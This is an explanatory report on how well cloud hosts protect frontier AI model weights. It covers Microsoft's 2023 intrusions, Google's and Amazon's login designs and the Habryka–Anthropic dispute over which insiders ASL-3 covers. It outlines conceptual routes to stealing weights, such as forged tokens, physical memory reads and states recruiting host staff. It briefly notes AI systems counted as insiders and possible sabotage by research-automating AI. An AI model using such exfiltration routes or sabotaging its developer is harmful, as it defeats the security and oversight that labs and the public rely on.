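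Companies also share intelligence with one another. When Anthropic found a network of fraudulent dating apps running on Claude and other companies' models, it gave the details to the other labs and sent evidence about the apps to Apple and Google. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives its members another way to share intelligence. A lab could therefore receive a good deal of intelligence from companies that do not host its weights.

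The best reply is that a host can act on its own network faster than an outsider can. A host can disconnect a server or block a transfer itself, while an outsider has to find the right person at the lab and persuade them that the threat is real. This matters because intrusions can move quickly. In one that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a thief then copied two terabytes of weights, the transfer would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or less than half an hour at ten gigabits per second, so a warning the next morning would come too late to stop the theft.

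But the host first has to recognise the theft. Labs routinely copy weights between sites, and a thief with a stolen login may look like an engineer doing the same. The lab knows which copies it has scheduled, so the host's speed helps most if the two agree in advance what normal traffic looks like and who may stop a transfer. The lab can also set automatic limits on outgoing data, which work even if nobody recognises the attacker.

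Another limit is that a host can act quickly only within its own network. Anthropic's models run on all three hyperscalers' clouds, and Amazon cannot disconnect a server at Google. But thieves sometimes rent machines from a hyperscaler. One criminal in Anthropic's report ran a system for collecting stolen credentials on ten Amazon servers. If someone sent stolen weights to servers like these, Amazon could shut them down even if the lab had never been its customer.

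## How have the hyperscalers fared against state attackers?

Governments attack hyperscalers for many reasons besides AI, so past attacks offer evidence about whether these companies can withstand states. Hackers from China stole intellectual property from Google in 2009 and used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email in 2023. Russian intelligence read Microsoft executives' email a few months later, and Iranian drones wrecked Amazon data centres in 2026. There is no public sign that any of these attackers reached a frontier model's weights.

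### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, as well as more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major hacks.

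The hackers got in by forging proof that they had already logged in. When someone signs in, the login system issues a token, a digital pass with a cryptographic signature. The online service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could sign its own tokens.

The key still worked, although Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. The key belonged to the login system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but because of a software flaw, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments, accepted it too. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

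The State Department detected the intrusion using a rule its analysts had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alarm when something unusual read a mailbox. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. State contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft took ten more days to realise that someone was forging tokens. The Commerce Department lacked the licence, so it could not look back at what the hackers had done. Microsoft first told the department that the theft had happened on 21 June, but logs later showed that the hackers were in the department's mailboxes on 6 June.

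This case is evidence against the idea that a host will detect intruders its customers would miss. A lab in the State Department's position would want access to the host's logs and its own staff to review them.

Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating nine months later. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence that any dump contained the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

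Microsoft does know that the same group was inside its corporate network between April and August 2021, looking for information about login systems. Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company it bought in 2020, before Microsoft gave that engineer a corporate login. If the group took the key during that intrusion, it had it for about two years before Microsoft found out.

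By early July 2023 Microsoft had revoked the key, fixed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

### A guessed password

Microsoft's next known intruder needed much less skill to get in. In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, the Russian intelligence group that Amazon later caught using hacked websites, tried a few likely passwords against many accounts, a technique called password spraying. One password worked on an old test account. From there the group reached a small share of Microsoft's corporate email, including messages belonging to senior leaders and to cybersecurity and legal staff. At first it seemed to be looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

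Microsoft detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it in January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Schneier (2024) asked in *Microsoft Executives Hacked* how a disused test account had access to executives' email and why it had no two-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond the password).

The hackers were still attacking Microsoft in March. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024) quotes Microsoft's statement that they had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems. In February they had made up to ten times as many password-spray attempts as in January. Microsoft had found no evidence that they compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. But some of the stolen emails contained secrets, such as passwords, that customers had shared with Microsoft. A lab that emails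 such secrets to its host could lose them this way even if its own systems are secure.

Even SL4 allows for some successful attacks by states, but this one is harder to excuse because a lone hacker with the $10,000 budget that RAND describes could presumably have guessed the same password.

### Engineers in China

The third episode concerns a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited. In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the US Defense Department for nearly a decade. The department requires people who handle its most sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this rule by employing "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the foreign engineers' commands for them.

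The escorts often knew too little to judge what they were typing. One contractor advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour, and its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme said an escort would have no idea if a harmless-looking script did something malicious, though he thought it could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests for safety.

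Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts, but the security plan it gave the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In December a new law banned anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from accessing those systems. By then the Pentagon had not said what its own investigation found, according to ProPublica.

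The law covers the Pentagon's cloud, not the commercial clouds where labs run most of their models. A lab also can't rely too heavily on a government's approval of its host. According to the Online News Association's *Zero Trust*, ProPublica's Renee Dudley later found that reviewers at FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, had deferred to Microsoft even when they had serious concerns about its products.

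### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft launched its main response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, the same month that Midnight Blizzard broke in. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) estimated the work to date at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Robert Joyce, who had sat on the Board that criticised the company, credited it in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) with significant effort to clear out old technology and improve its basic security.

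Microsoft's latest update, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), suggests that the job is far from finished. Microsoft had met its target on three objectives, was close on three and had made significant progress on twelve. The work addresses the right weaknesses. Microsoft has tightened its login controls, strengthened the separation between tenants (the areas that hold different customers or test systems), and built a chip for Azure that keeps cryptographic keys in protected hardware. But Microsoft is assessing its own progress, and the number of objectives it has met doesn't show how many attacks it now stops.

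Some of the 2026 attacks went through customers' accounts. In October Microsoft reported in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) that the state group Storm-0940 had used an AI system called ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. The group then abused application credentials, which programs use to log in, across Microsoft 365 customers. In August a hacker claimed to have stolen millions of records from the Azure accounts of several large companies, including McDonald's and Vodafone, according to Arghire's *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* (2026).

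A lab could lose its own credentials through a supplier in the same way, however good its host's defences are.

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent incidents, including a November breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud service, and breaches at smaller AI hosts. Cloud One runs on several companies' clouds, so blaming any one hyperscaler for the breach would require knowing how the attackers got in.

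### How Google rebuilt its login system

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. It disclosed the attack four weeks later in *A new approach to China* (2010), but did not say how long the hackers had been inside its systems. The hackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies in the same campaign, now known as Operation Aurora. Security researchers found that they got in through a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. The hackers had also tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, although Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, noted that the Chinese government's role was unclear.

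After the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the Aurora group. The Aurora hackers had wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how the companies managed the keys. So linked attackers with similar interests targeted Google and Microsoft about 14 years apart.

In between, Google rebuilt its login system. It now relies as far as possible on stateful tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them. A forger with a stolen key can still produce a valid signature, but the database has no entry for the forged token, so Google rejects it. Google also automated key replacement where it could, required staff to log in with a physical security device, and adopted a "zero trust" network, where being inside the company's network does not by itself give a user access.

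Amazon took a different approach. It gives each user or role its own key and derives narrower signing keys from it. The customer's software signs each request separately, and the signature authorises only that action. There is no general-purpose pass for a thief to copy and reuse. The Cyber Safety Review Board set out what Microsoft's consumer login system had lacked, and the main differences were these:

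| Safeguard | What it does | Microsoft's consumer login system in 2023 | Another company's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic key replacement | Makes a stolen key expire quickly | Manual, then stopped in 2021 | Google automated it where possible |
| Record of issued tokens | Exposes forged tokens | Accepted tokens it had not issued | Google checks tokens against a database where possible |
| Keys limited in scope | Limits how many accounts one stolen key can open | One key signed for all consumers | Amazon gives each user or role its own key |
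| Proof tied to one request | Stops a thief from reusing a stolen pass | Anyone holding a token could use it | Amazon's customers sign each request |

The Board judged that each of these safeguards would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. Competitors already used them, so Microsoft could not credibly argue that they were impractical.

### Drones over the Gulf

In March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that drones or missiles had struck three of them. But Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again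 later in March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026).

Amazon announced in September that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had rebuilt elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*.

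Destroying a copy of a model's weights is a different kind of harm from stealing one. A lab that loses a data centre loses computing capacity, and perhaps service in that region, but it can reload the weights from another site. After a theft, someone else also has the weights, and the lab may not know it.

Keeping spare copies in distant places protects a model against drones, but each copy gives a thief another target. A lab worried mainly about theft can learn little from the strikes about how well Amazon guards data. The strikes are more relevant to deciding where to put data centres, and perhaps whether to share a host with an army. A strike could still help a thief if it drove away the guards and left the servers exposed. The lab would then depend on its disks being encrypted and the keys being held elsewhere.

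### What can the record show?

The known intrusions reached email, source code and login systems. They did not test the security of the machines that run models, or the protections that Nitro and Titan give those machines. A company with a poorly run office network can still secure its servers well.

But the two are not fully separate, because login systems decide who may use the servers. Microsoft was confident that Storm-0558 had entered only Exchange Online, but the Board found that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft applications and on outside applications that trusted Microsoft's login system. If a lab's engineers sign in through their host, an attacker who could forge those logins might copy whatever the engineers are allowed to copy. The lab can reduce this risk by requiring an additional approval that the host's login system cannot grant.

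The record also leaves out every theft that nobody noticed. Storm-0558 might have stayed hidden much longer if one customer had not bought the log and written the rule that exposed it. Microsoft could not be sure when the intrusion had started, because it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Cloud companies also do not always publish flaws that they can fix without their customers' help. A short list of known intrusions could therefore be the result of strong defences, poor detection or companies not disclosing what they find.

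A long list of intrusions is also ambiguous, because the biggest companies attract the most attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states make 1,000 serious attempts a year on a large host, which stops 99.8% of them, and 50 on a small host, which stops 98%. The large host suffers two intrusions a year and the small one suffers one, even though each attempt on the large host is a tenth as likely to succeed.

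That defence of the big hosts is incomplete. A lab needs to consider its total chance of losing its weights, and moving to a large host also exposes it to attacks meant for the host's other customers. Storm-0558, for example, was after diplomats' email, but the key it used would have opened almost anyone's email.

### Is Microsoft weaker than Google and Amazon?

Many people in security think Microsoft has been weaker than its competitors, and for login systems in 2023 the evidence is good. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had Microsoft's full cooperation and interviewed its competitors, named safeguards that they used and Microsoft did not. It also found that the other major cloud companies had all worked to address the threat that Aurora revealed. A few months later, Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft through an account without two-factor authentication, which makes it harder to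 dismiss the first failure as bad luck.

The case for ranking the three companies' security overall is weaker. The Board investigated a breach at Microsoft, but it relied on briefings from Google and Amazon to describe their systems. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of either company. Microsoft also runs email for a large part of the US government, which gives spies an unusually strong reason to attack it. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked about digital escorts, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's arrangement was exceptional.

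The comparison is also becoming outdated. Microsoft has since spent tens of thousands of engineer-years on repairs, but no outside body has assessed them as thoroughly as the Board examined the original failure. A lab could reasonably ask more of Microsoft than of Google or Amazon before trusting it with weights, starting with proof that the old login weaknesses are gone. But it would be a mistake to treat Google or Amazon as proven against state attackers just because less is known about their failures.

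The record leaves open whether hyperscalers can defend a small, isolated set of machines at SL4 or SL5, but it shows that Microsoft's corporate network was not that secure in 2023. A lab that relies on its host for this level of security therefore needs the host to isolate the machines holding the weights from its own email, test accounts and support staff. Anthropic needs this from all three companies, because its models run on all three clouds and a thief would have to succeed at only one.

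## Who inside a partner company could reach the weights?

Unlike the attackers in the known breaches at Google and Microsoft, some of a host's own staff would not have to break in, because they already run the buildings and machines that hold the weights. The main objection to hosting is that each partner adds more of these people, and the lab does not hire, vet or supervise them.

The most detailed public dispute about insiders at partner companies concerns Anthropic. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could arrange for Claude's weights to be extracted, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee,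 replied.

### What Anthropic had promised

The policy is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It requires stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon. In version 2.2, which was in force when Habryka wrote, one goal of ASL-3 was for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

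Anthropic's list of the attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop included terrorists, hacktivists, organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", as well as state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the security measures as protection against "non-state threat actors". It did not present ASL-3 as protection against the state attackers for whom RAND designed SL4 and SL5.

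Eight days before that launch, Anthropic narrowed the promise. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in its public list of policy versions. The promise had previously excluded insiders only if they were highly sophisticated and working for a state. An amended footnote now excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as any insider who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. The category therefore depends on access, not skill. Insiders without such access pose a "basic" risk, which the standard still covers.

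Anthropic argued that the exclusion made little difference to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. It said a bioweapons disaster would become likely if many people had access to an unguarded model, but that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through theft, since few employees could steal a model. It also said the danger from AI that automates research came mainly from sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft.

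The point about numbers is weak, because a single thief can sell or publish a copy of the weights. The exclusion may also weaken protection against criminals, whom ASL-3 is still meant to stop. Criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, and a system that cannot stop a privileged employee may not stop criminals who use that employee's login.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka argued from the principle that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and he took this to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He did not think these companies could be among the ten or so groups exempted from this promise. He reasoned that an attack from inside their buildings would need neither a state's backing nor an unknown software flaw, and that if Amazon and Google were exempt, far more than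 ten organisations would be too.

Next he argued that the weights were within these companies' reach. Customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would offer it too, so he inferred that the weights sat in a large number of ordinary data centres. (This evidence is indirect, because a cloud company can forward a request from one region to machines in another.) He thought it unlikely that Anthropic could watch the data centres' cameras or had tamper-proof records of who had touched each server. Even with such access, it would struggle to verify what a host told it about where the servers were and how they were set up.

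A senior executive who wanted a copy could have staff alter the access logs, or have a new copy of Claude started on a machine prepared for the purpose. A competent team with unlimited physical access to the running server could then read the weights from its memory. Anthropic had published a paper on measures that would make this close to impossible, but Habryka noted that most of them were not standard practice in data centres.

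He complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised to do. He did not consider its choice especially reckless, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

In a postscript, Habryka suggested that the new partnership with Microsoft had made matters much worse. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so attackers with much less access than an executive might now be able to steal the weights. He said he was really not confident of this, and his caution was justified, because the public evidence against Microsoft concerns its login systems and office network more than its data centres.

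### Anthropic's replies

Clinton answered that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including every cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

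The follow-up makes Clinton's original answer much less reassuring. If ASL-3 does not cover executives, a host's executives could still take the weights even if Anthropic applies ASL-3 in every data centre.

Karnofsky said the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted it was realistic. He did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At AI's current level of capability, he worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them.

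Later in the discussion, Karnofsky said that the attackers Anthropic had to stop did include partner staff with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. But he stressed that the judgement was not his to make, and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

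### Whose employees are insiders?

Much of the dispute depends on who counts as an "insider". If only Anthropic's own staff count, an Amazon executive who orders the theft of Claude's weights is engaged in corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to stop. If anyone with access to the machines counts, the same executive is a sophisticated insider, against whom ASL-3 offers no protection.

The wording supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and justified the May change by citing the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. It also promised to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, but that does little to settle the question, since Anthropic could meet that requirement by keeping outside hackers away from the partner's machines.

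Habryka had discussed the policy with 5 to 15 people and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He also asked Claude and Gemini, and their answers supported his view. He thought there was about a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him. Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of an insider is not limited to employees. Another commenter pointed out that RAND had given employees as just an example of insiders, although its report hardly mentions anyone else.

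Karnofsky also thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company has its own motives for keeping them few and well vetted. That argument is weaker for a partner's staff, because Anthropic can choose and vet its own employees but has to rely on Amazon to choose and vet Amazon's.

Habryka thought the broad definition led to absurd results, since Anthropic could send its weights to the chief executive of a rival company, with a request not to use them, and still comply with its policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was outside the scope of ASL-3. His reply addresses the worry that Anthropic would not care about such a theft, but not the complaint that its policy does not commit it to preventing one.

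Karnofsky later narrowed his own definition, saying he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves and was not sure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights". Presumably very few people at a host have permission to handle Claude's weights, so on this definition ASL-3 covers nearly all of a host's staff after all. The dispute then becomes whether Anthropic's protections would stop them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, while Habryka guessed that many senior people could manage it. Neither offered evidence that an outsider could check.

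Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major hosts, choose a different word, or at least define "insider" clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the new wording does not settle the matter:

- In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated the old definition, including the phrase about systems that process weights. It listed corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and did not specify whose staff count as insiders.
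- Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, contains no definition. One passage refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so the word must cover some people who are not employees, but the only others named there are contractors. Another passage counts AI systems as insiders.
- Anthropic's next risk report, in August, again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them, or state attackers with new chains of unknown flaws.

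In the July policy's recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by a credible shared safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Google is both a host and a rival lab. If it and Anthropic were bound by such a regime, Anthropic could stop defending against Google's executives without deciding whether they are insiders.

### Dozens of people or thousands?

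Habryka thought the two definitions covered very different numbers of people. He and the people he consulted had understood the exemption to apply to about 50 to 100 people. He believed the number was 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the hosts with access to the machines. He gave no calculation for either estimate. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber those who did.

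Habryka's larger figure was for people who could get at the machines, while Karnofsky meant people with permission to handle the weights. Habryka later said that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, depending on whom the hosts had authorised.

The number of people with access matters most if the danger comes from individuals. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. In reality, most people who can touch a server could not get anything useful out of it alone. But even a much smaller individual risk adds up over a workforce of thousands, which helps explain why some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the low tens.

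This calculation does not apply to a theft ordered by a company's leaders, for which the number of companies matters more than the number of employees.

### Would other safeguards stop them?

Many cloud customers use hosts that could in theory read their data, and they reduce that risk with other measures, called compensating controls. Dave Kasten, who had debated Habryka in an earlier LessWrong thread, objected that Habryka had shown no specific failure in these controls. As he understood it, Claude's weights ran in a locked-down environment that received keys only when needed, inside buildings designed to resist insiders. The same companies host Top Secret work for the US government. Kasten said a more specific argument could easily change his mind, and conceded that the hosts employ former state hackers who are used to getting past strong defences.

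Habryka replied by describing an attack in which an executive goes to a server running Claude and manipulates the hardware so that it copies the weights to storage, or reads them from the connection between the processor and its memory. He said that nobody he had talked to in computer security thought an ordinary data centre could withstand this, and that Claude ran in ordinary data centres. He offered Kasten a two-to-one bet on what an independent expert would conclude.

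Kasten had a point, because Habryka relied on a general principle about physical access and did not know which controls Anthropic had negotiated with its hosts. But only Anthropic and the hosts could supply those details, and they have security reasons not to.

The outside evidence covers only part of the problem. Redford and Kuan's review of Amazon's Nitro system gives some reason to think that a single administrator at a keyboard cannot read a customer's data. But the review did not cover physical access to the machines or changes to the system, and an executive could order either.

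Anthropic's published controls do not fill this gap. Several restrict the lab's own employees, who need a hardware key and an approved device to log in and can run only approved software. They don't stop a technician standing beside a server in Amazon's building. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments and where anyone can store the weights. These limits would hinder the technician more, but Anthropic enforces the storage limit with the cloud's policy tools, which the host controls. Hardware that prevents the host from reading the weights would address the problem more directly, if it works well enough.

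### Theft by a company, an employee or a spy

A partner might steal the weights as a company, on its executives' orders. One of its employees might steal them alone. Or a foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee to help. The argument over the word "insider" affects these dangers differently:

| Thief | ASL-3 if partner staff can be insiders | ASL-3 if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The partner itself | Excluded, if the executives count as having access | Covered, as corporate espionage |
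| An employee acting alone | Depends on the employee's access | No listed group clearly fits |
| An employee working for a state | Excluded | Excluded, as a state operation aimed at Anthropic |

Habryka was mainly concerned with theft by a company. He put the chance that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was a very big deal but shows that large companies do take such risks. Both figures are one person's guesses, and the 6% refers to an attempt, which might fail.

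Even 6% may be too high. A host that stole from a lab would risk losing the trust of all its cloud customers and its income from selling the lab's models. Everyone who extracted the weights or worked with them afterwards would have to keep the secret. The host's contract with the lab might also give it lawful access to some of what it wanted.

But Karnofsky's reassurance applied only until AI became far more capable, and the temptation to steal weights has grown since he wrote. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos 5 model to invited users because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways of copying a model's abilities. Still, a copy stolen by Google or Microsoft would probably be less dangerous than one held by a hostile government or a criminal gang, because both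 companies have their own safety staff and answer to American courts.

An employee acting alone is a more ordinary danger, and people at outside companies do sometimes abuse their access. The same commentary reports that in April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to the restricted model Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not get any weights. Stealing weights from a data centre is much harder for one person, who has to get past two-person rules, cameras and logs, move terabytes of data unnoticed and then find a buyer. Amazon and Google designed many of their safeguards against this kind of thief.

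A state that recruits an employee removes several of these obstacles. It can supply money, tools and instructions, and it wants the weights for itself, so nobody has to find a buyer. The recruit may only need to plug in a small device that lets the state's hackers carry out the theft. An intelligence service can also search a large workforce for someone in debt or with family in its country, and it can try to recruit two people if the host has a two-person rule. Microsoft used engineers in China to work on Pentagon systems, which shows that a host may give sensitive work to people a foreign government can easily pressure.

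For these reasons, recruitment by a state seems the most plausible and most harmful way for a partner's staff to cause a successful theft. No public case shows this happening to a frontier lab's weights, so this judgement rests on states' motives and resources. ASL-3 does not cover state recruitment however Anthropic defines "insider", so settling that definition would not reduce the danger.

A lab with its own data centres would also need technicians, whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. The extra risk from a partner therefore depends on how many more people can reach the weights, and on whether the partner screens and monitors them better than the lab would. A large host may well do this better than a young company, but Anthropic has to trust staff at three hosts. It is also adding computing capacity at providers whose security is more developed at some than at others.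 In August, Anthropic listed this among the reasons its weights will become harder to protect.

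## What access to the weights do partners get by contract?

If a contract already lets a partner use a lab's weights, the partner does not need to steal them. Labs sign such contracts in return for money, computing power and customers, and each contract can give more people access to the weights without any breach of security.

A host supplies the machines, and a reseller also runs the model for its own customers. A licence also lets the partner use the model for its own purposes. Microsoft, for example, hosts and resells OpenAI's models, and its licence lets it use them in Copilot, its AI assistant.

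A host that used a lab's weights in its own product without permission would presumably breach its contract, and the lab could sue. A partner licensed to use the weights that way could do so lawfully, and the lab would have to rely on whatever limits it had negotiated.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft and OpenAI, partners since 2019, have changed the terms of Microsoft's licence at least twice since the start of 2025. In January 2025, the licence was due to run until 2030. Microsoft (2025) described it as covering OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products like Copilot.

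Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, as OpenAI was restructuring its business. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032. They would also cover models that OpenAI builds after it reaches AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a human can), "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would expire in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

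Microsoft said that research does not include a model's weights, its architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning it, and that it keeps its rights to all of these. The earlier cut-off for research therefore does not apply to the weights of released models, and Microsoft's rights to them presumably last until 2032. But models that OpenAI builds only for research or internal use do count as research, so Microsoft's rights to those end by 2030 at the latest. Until then, Microsoft appears to have rights even to models that OpenAI has never released, which may be the ones a foreign government would most want.

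Under a further amendment announced in April (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), this allowed OpenAI to make deals with Microsoft's rivals, such as Amazon, which now sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

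| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Until 2030 | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Rights to research methods | Not listed separately | Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Exclusivity | OpenAI's API only on Azure | Exclusive IP rights, and API only on Azure, until AGI | Licence not exclusive; OpenAI may use any cloud |

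Nothing in the April announcement suggests that Microsoft lost access to the weights. The amendment lets OpenAI give other companies similar access, so it probably increases the number of companies that hold the weights. It also made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress, whereas the October agreement had tied them to AGI. Microsoft did not say whether the expert panel can still end its research rights early.

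### What Microsoft may do with the weights

Microsoft is allowed to build OpenAI's models into its own products, and it may be able to use them to develop competing models. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. Microsoft described these limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have prevented it from using OpenAI's IP to train a model as large as the best of 2025.

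The companies have not said whether this includes distilling OpenAI's models. If it does, Microsoft may lawfully do what Chinese companies did to Claude through thousands of false accounts. It could also do so far more easily, because a company that runs the weights itself faces no account bans or usage limits and can record the model's full reasoning.

Microsoft has had actual access to the weights of OpenAI's models, not just a contractual right to them. According to a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, which Lokmat Times carried in an agency summary, a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the models' weights and code, but most did not. A careful company would restrict access this way, but the report is three years old, and Microsoft has since put the models into many more products.

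In their announcements, the companies do not say how many copies Microsoft has, where it keeps them, how many people can use them, or what security standard it must meet. The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" is vague. The companies also do not explain what happens to Microsoft's copies in 2032. OpenAI could demand that Microsoft delete them, but it would struggle to verify that no copy remained. By then GPT-4 will be nine years old and probably worth little to a thief, but a model that OpenAI released in 2031 could still be very valuable.

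### Who runs Claude on each cloud?

Anthropic sells Claude through all three hyperscalers, but it does not give them all the same job. The main options are these:

| Service | Who runs Claude | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's infrastructure |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages |
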